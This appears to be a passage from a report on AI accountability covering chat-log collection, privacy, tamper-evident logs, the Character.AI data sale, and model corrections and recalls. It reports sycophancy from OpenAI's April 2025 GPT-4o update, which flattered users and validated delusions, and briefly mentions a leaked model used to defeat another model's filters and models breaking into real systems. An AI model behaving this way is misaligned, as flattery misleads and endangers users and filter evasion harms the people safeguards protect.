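Researchers can get records directly from users instead of from the company. Zhao, Ren and colleagues built *WildChat* (2024) by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a public website to users who agreed to let them collect and publish their conversations. They gathered about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, and OpenAI had no opportunity to redact them.

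The users weren't typical, however. The website was on Hugging Face, a platform popular with programmers, and people who knew that strangers might read their chats presumably typed different things than they would have in private. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a user who pastes in a sister's email to get help with a reply shares it without her consent. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found identifying information in 48% of the WildChat conversations about translation that it examined.

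Europeans can also use their right to a copy of their personal data to download their chats and give them to a researcher. This is slower, but the researcher can interview the donor and learn what happened after the chats, which no company log contains. However, donors can delete their most embarrassing conversations first, and those may be the ones that matter to the research.

### Running approved queries

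A researcher can also study records without receiving a copy. Suppose she wants to know whether a chatbot ranks CVs differently depending on applicants' names. She writes a program and tests it on invented conversations. The company checks the program and runs it on the real logs, on its own servers. The program finds requests to rank CVs, changes the names, submits the CVs to the model again and compares the rankings. The researcher receives only a table of average ranks, but she can use it to answer her question, which she couldn't do with Clio.

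Even totals can reveal information about individuals. Suppose one query shows that 41 users who joined before 3 March discussed suicide, and another shows that 42 who joined before 4 March did. If only one person joined on 3 March, the researcher can infer that this person discussed suicide. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise to the totals, but the noise makes small groups harder to study.

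A researcher who can't browse the conversations won't notice a problem she didn't think to look for, and the company can reject an awkward query. It could also run her program on incomplete logs, perhaps by mistake, and the resulting table would look normal.

### Proving that nobody altered a log

Cryptography can show whether someone has changed a log since a certain date. A hash function, which text watermarks also use, gives a completely different code if even one character of its input changes. To protect a log, the company calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the previous code:

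hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The broker's agent ordered 40 cartons of gloves at step 7 of 9. Suppose the broker sends the final code, h₉, to the clinic that day. A month later, during the dispute, the broker changes 40 to 4 in its log. This changes h₇, and therefore h₈ and h₉. The clinic recalculates the codes from the altered log, gets a different h₉ from the one it received, and knows the log has changed. If the broker had kept all the codes to itself, it could have recalculated them and nobody would have noticed.

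A more elaborate version arranges the codes in a tree, so a company can prove that one entry is in a log without revealing the others. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 codes.

But a log can be unaltered and still incomplete, because the codes cover only what the company wrote down. If the broker's software never recorded step 7, the remaining eight entries would still form a valid chain. The codes also don't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. A company can also leave records out of a search by mistake. Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts when it first looked for cases of its models breaking into real systems. A check for altered entries would have found nothing wrong with the transcripts it did search.

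To detect omissions, an auditor needs evidence from outside the log. The wholesaler's copy of the order would reveal the missing step. For a chatbot, the company could automatically give users a signed receipt for each conversation, which an auditor could then look up. If a share q of conversations is missing and the auditor checks n receipts at random,

chance of finding at least one omission = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

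If 1% of conversations are missing, an auditor who checks 300 receipts has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing conversation. If only one in 100,000 is missing, the auditor needs about 300,000 receipts for the same chance. A company could therefore probably hide a few terrible conversations, unless the people involved had kept their receipts.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

All these methods require somebody to keep the records, which puts the privacy of the people in them at risk. Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the assets for sale included chats from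 more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the children had discussed self-harm and suicide.

According to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), the sale also included IP addresses and the internal risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Such scores may help a company protect vulnerable teenagers, but a buyer could also use them to identify those teenagers.

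A court filing by the Justice Department's bankruptcy office quotes Character.AI's chatbot describing itself to users as "a safe, confidential space" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). But the privacy policy allowed Character.AI to transfer personal data if the company was sold. Character.AI had updated that policy on 1 July, while already looking for a buyer.

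Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it, opened the bidding for the platform at $10 million. Hong reports that the proposed agreement didn't limit how the buyer could use or resell the data. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the judge made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. According to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*, the court had also ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to advise it on any sale.

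Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will keep running the platform, that adults will keep their chats, which will transfer with the platform, and that under-18 users' accounts will not transfer. The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Excluding children's accounts is a big improvement, but it may not exclude all the chats children wrote. Someone who wrote to a chatbot at 15 and is now 19 no longer has an under-18 account, and some children will have given a false age at sign-up. The states had asked the court to protect chats that users wrote as minors, which is a better test. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high privacy standards but states no limits on what the buyer can do with adults' chats.

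Deleting everything would have prevented the sale of the chats but could also have destroyed evidence. At least seven families have sued Character.AI over suicides or other harm, and without the logs, such families might have to rely on whatever remained on a child's phone. Researchers would also be unable to study how vulnerable people used the service.

These reasons justify keeping some records, but not keeping 21 million accounts' chats indefinitely in a form that a company can sell. A lawsuit needs the conversations of the people involved, and a researcher can often work with a sample. A court could order a bankrupt company to preserve those records with an independent custodian and delete the rest, except for the chats of users who choose to move them to the new owner. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted by Smalley, argues that customers should at the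 very least have to opt in before a company sells their data. Short retention limits, like the 30 days that some AI companies apply to business traffic, would leave less data to sell, but also less evidence for a family that discovers the harm months later.

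## Correcting, restricting and withdrawing deployed systems

Records of a fault are of little use unless somebody acts on them. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is connected with standardised corrective actions. For an AI system, a corrective action can be as small as adding a line to a model's instructions or as large as taking the model off the market.

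### From new instructions to a recall

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of what developers can do if a released model turns out to be dangerous. Researchers had written a lot about testing models before release but very little about this problem. The options fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. Developers can combine them. In one hypothetical case, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, and people start running AI agents that attack a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

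The main options, from mild to severe, differ in speed and in whom they harm:

| Action | Example | Time needed once the company decides | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change instructions or filters | OpenAI's new instructions for GPT-4o in April 2025 | Hours | Users whose harmless requests a stricter filter blocks |
| Limit a feature or group of users | Waymo's halt to freeway trips in May 2026 | Hours to days | People who used the feature safely |
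| Return to an earlier version | OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback | About a day | Users who preferred the new version, or whom the old version's faults affect |
| Suspend the service | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company pulled within 16 hours | Almost none if the company runs the system itself | Everyone who depends on it |
| Recall | Waymo's software recall in June 2026 | Three weeks for cars that Waymo owned; much longer if customers hold the product | Users who must wait for a fix or do without |

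A recall doesn't have to send anything back to a factory. For software, it can be an update that the company installs remotely.

Companies now use many of these measures. Anthropic and OpenAI ban accounts, and Anthropic sends some biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The 2023 proposal also recommended telling the authorities about serious incidents, which laws in the EU, California and New York now require in some cases. It is hard to know how much of this came from the proposal, because companies were already banning users and filtering outputs. The proposal also called for a standard approach across the industry, but there seems to have been less progress on that.

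### OpenAI's flattering update

Over 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose someone asks whether to spend their savings on opening a café. One reply praises the plan, and another warns that the rent is higher than the likely sales. With invented scores, the balance between the signals decides which reply wins:

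| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Warning | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

OpenAI believes something like this happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

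The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' positive response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call."

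The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to win. Users can also rate a reply before they know its consequences. The person with the café plan might give the praise a thumbs-up that evening and lose the savings a year later. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Averages can also hide severe harm to a few people, and someone whose delusions the model is encouraging may rate it highly.

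OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release. Complaints soon became widespread, including reports that ChatGPT was supporting outright delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). These descriptions of particular replies probably revealed more than the average ratings had. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable, and it ended about five days after the release began.

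OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its most important promise was to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good. This promise may be hard to keep because testers will sometimes feel uneasy about a model that is fine. If OpenAI delays several good releases for this reason, it will be tempted to overrule its testers again.

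Going back to an earlier version also brings back that version's faults. Adam Raine died two weeks before this update, and his family's lawyer says ChatGPT validated everything he said. If so, ChatGPT was already dangerously agreeable for some users, and the rollback would not have fixed that.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions and recalls

Waymo's fault was easier to isolate because it happened only on freeways, where its driverless taxis kept entering lanes closed for construction. Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six cases in Phoenix in April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones because the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

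Waymo's safety committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving. The company decided on 8 June to issue a recall. It began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, all its cars capable of driverless operation had the update.

The update didn't solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. That is 11 incidents in 40 days, compared with 13 in 38 days in Waymo's earlier recall report. Neither source gives the distance Waymo's cars drove on freeways, so the update may have reduced incidents per mile even though the total fell only slightly.

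After two incidents in early November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

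The order became public on 17 November. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. Rides on city streets continued everywhere. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To return to freeways without one, Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The DMV has given no date for a decision.

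Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no permanent fix by the end of the month, so it is keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

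Another Waymo recall shows why regulators need to keep monitoring a system after a fix. In December 2025, the company reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had already received new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether that software had failed, because most of the violations it was looking at happened after the update.

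Waymo can apply narrow restrictions to its cars because it owns them all, knows which software each one runs and controls their routes. Freeways are also easy to exclude because they are clearly defined and a taxi can usually reach its destination without them. If Waymo had sold the cars, it would have had to notify thousands of owners. OpenAI also controlled every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, but flattery could appear in any conversation, so OpenAI could not prevent it by restricting the model in one setting.

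However, the restriction makes journeys slower, and some passengers will take a car with a human driver instead. Waymo's low injury rate can't show whether switching makes them less safe, because its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

### Who can order a withdrawal in the EU

California could act through a permit that Waymo needs to operate. The EU's AI Act gives authorities broader powers over AI products. It distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from recall, which also takes systems already in use out of service or disables them.

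Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national market surveillance authorities have the main power over products. If an authority finds that a CV-ranking product, for example, breaks the Act and puts applicants' rights at risk, it can give the vendor at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the product. If the vendor doesn't act, the authority can ban or withdraw the product in its own country and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If neither the Commission nor any member state objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must also restrict the product. The AI Office usually takes over this role when a company has built the product on its own general-purpose model.

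The authorities can't yet use this power widely, because the EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. Until then, few specific rules apply to a hiring product. Authorities can already act against systems the Act bans outright.

For general-purpose models, the Commission holds this power. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a provider that refuses one risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for information. The Commission can also accept binding promises from the provider instead.

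No authority appears to have used either article to withdraw an AI product or model by early December 2026. The Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August, so it is too early to conclude that it is reluctant to act. Italy's data protection authority had already used privacy law to force ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked the chatbot there for about four weeks.

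### Customers, attached users and downloaded copies

The longer a model has been in use, the more people its withdrawal can hurt. Microsoft could easily pull Tay after 16 hours, and Meta could pull its science model Galactica after three days, because few other products depended on them. But if a hospital used a model to summarise patients' records for emergency doctors and the developer suddenly withdrew it, the hospital could switch to another model, but nobody there would have checked the new model's summaries. If the original fault was minor, the sudden change could be more dangerous than the fault.

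O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange fallbacks with such customers in advance and reserve in their contracts the right to restrict a model. A developer could also keep the model running for approved customers whose work is critical to safety, but this exception would not always be safe. In another of their hypothetical cases, attackers use a leaked model to defeat the filters on a second company's model, and that company cuts off even its approved customers because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

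Developers also have a commercial reason to delay withdrawing a model, because customers may switch to a less careful competitor and not come back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to make shutdown a realistic choice.

Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers. GPT-4o had become too flattering in April, and its warmth may have been part of what people missed. Advance notice would give attached users time to adjust, but it would also prolong any harm the model is causing. A company could also let users keep their old conversations.

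Open-weight models are the hardest to withdraw. O'Brien and colleagues left them out of their proposal because its restrictions are largely unenforceable once anyone can download a model. The developer can remove the download page and publish a corrected version, and cloud companies can stop hosting the old one. But copies already downloaded remain until the people who have them choose to delete or replace them. An EU recall order to the developer wouldn't change this, because the developer doesn't control the computers where those copies are stored.

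This permanence also benefits some users. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using the version it tested, whatever the developer decides. That benefit may justify accepting permanence when a model's worst known fault is flattery, but the case is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a single remaining copy could be enough to provide that help.
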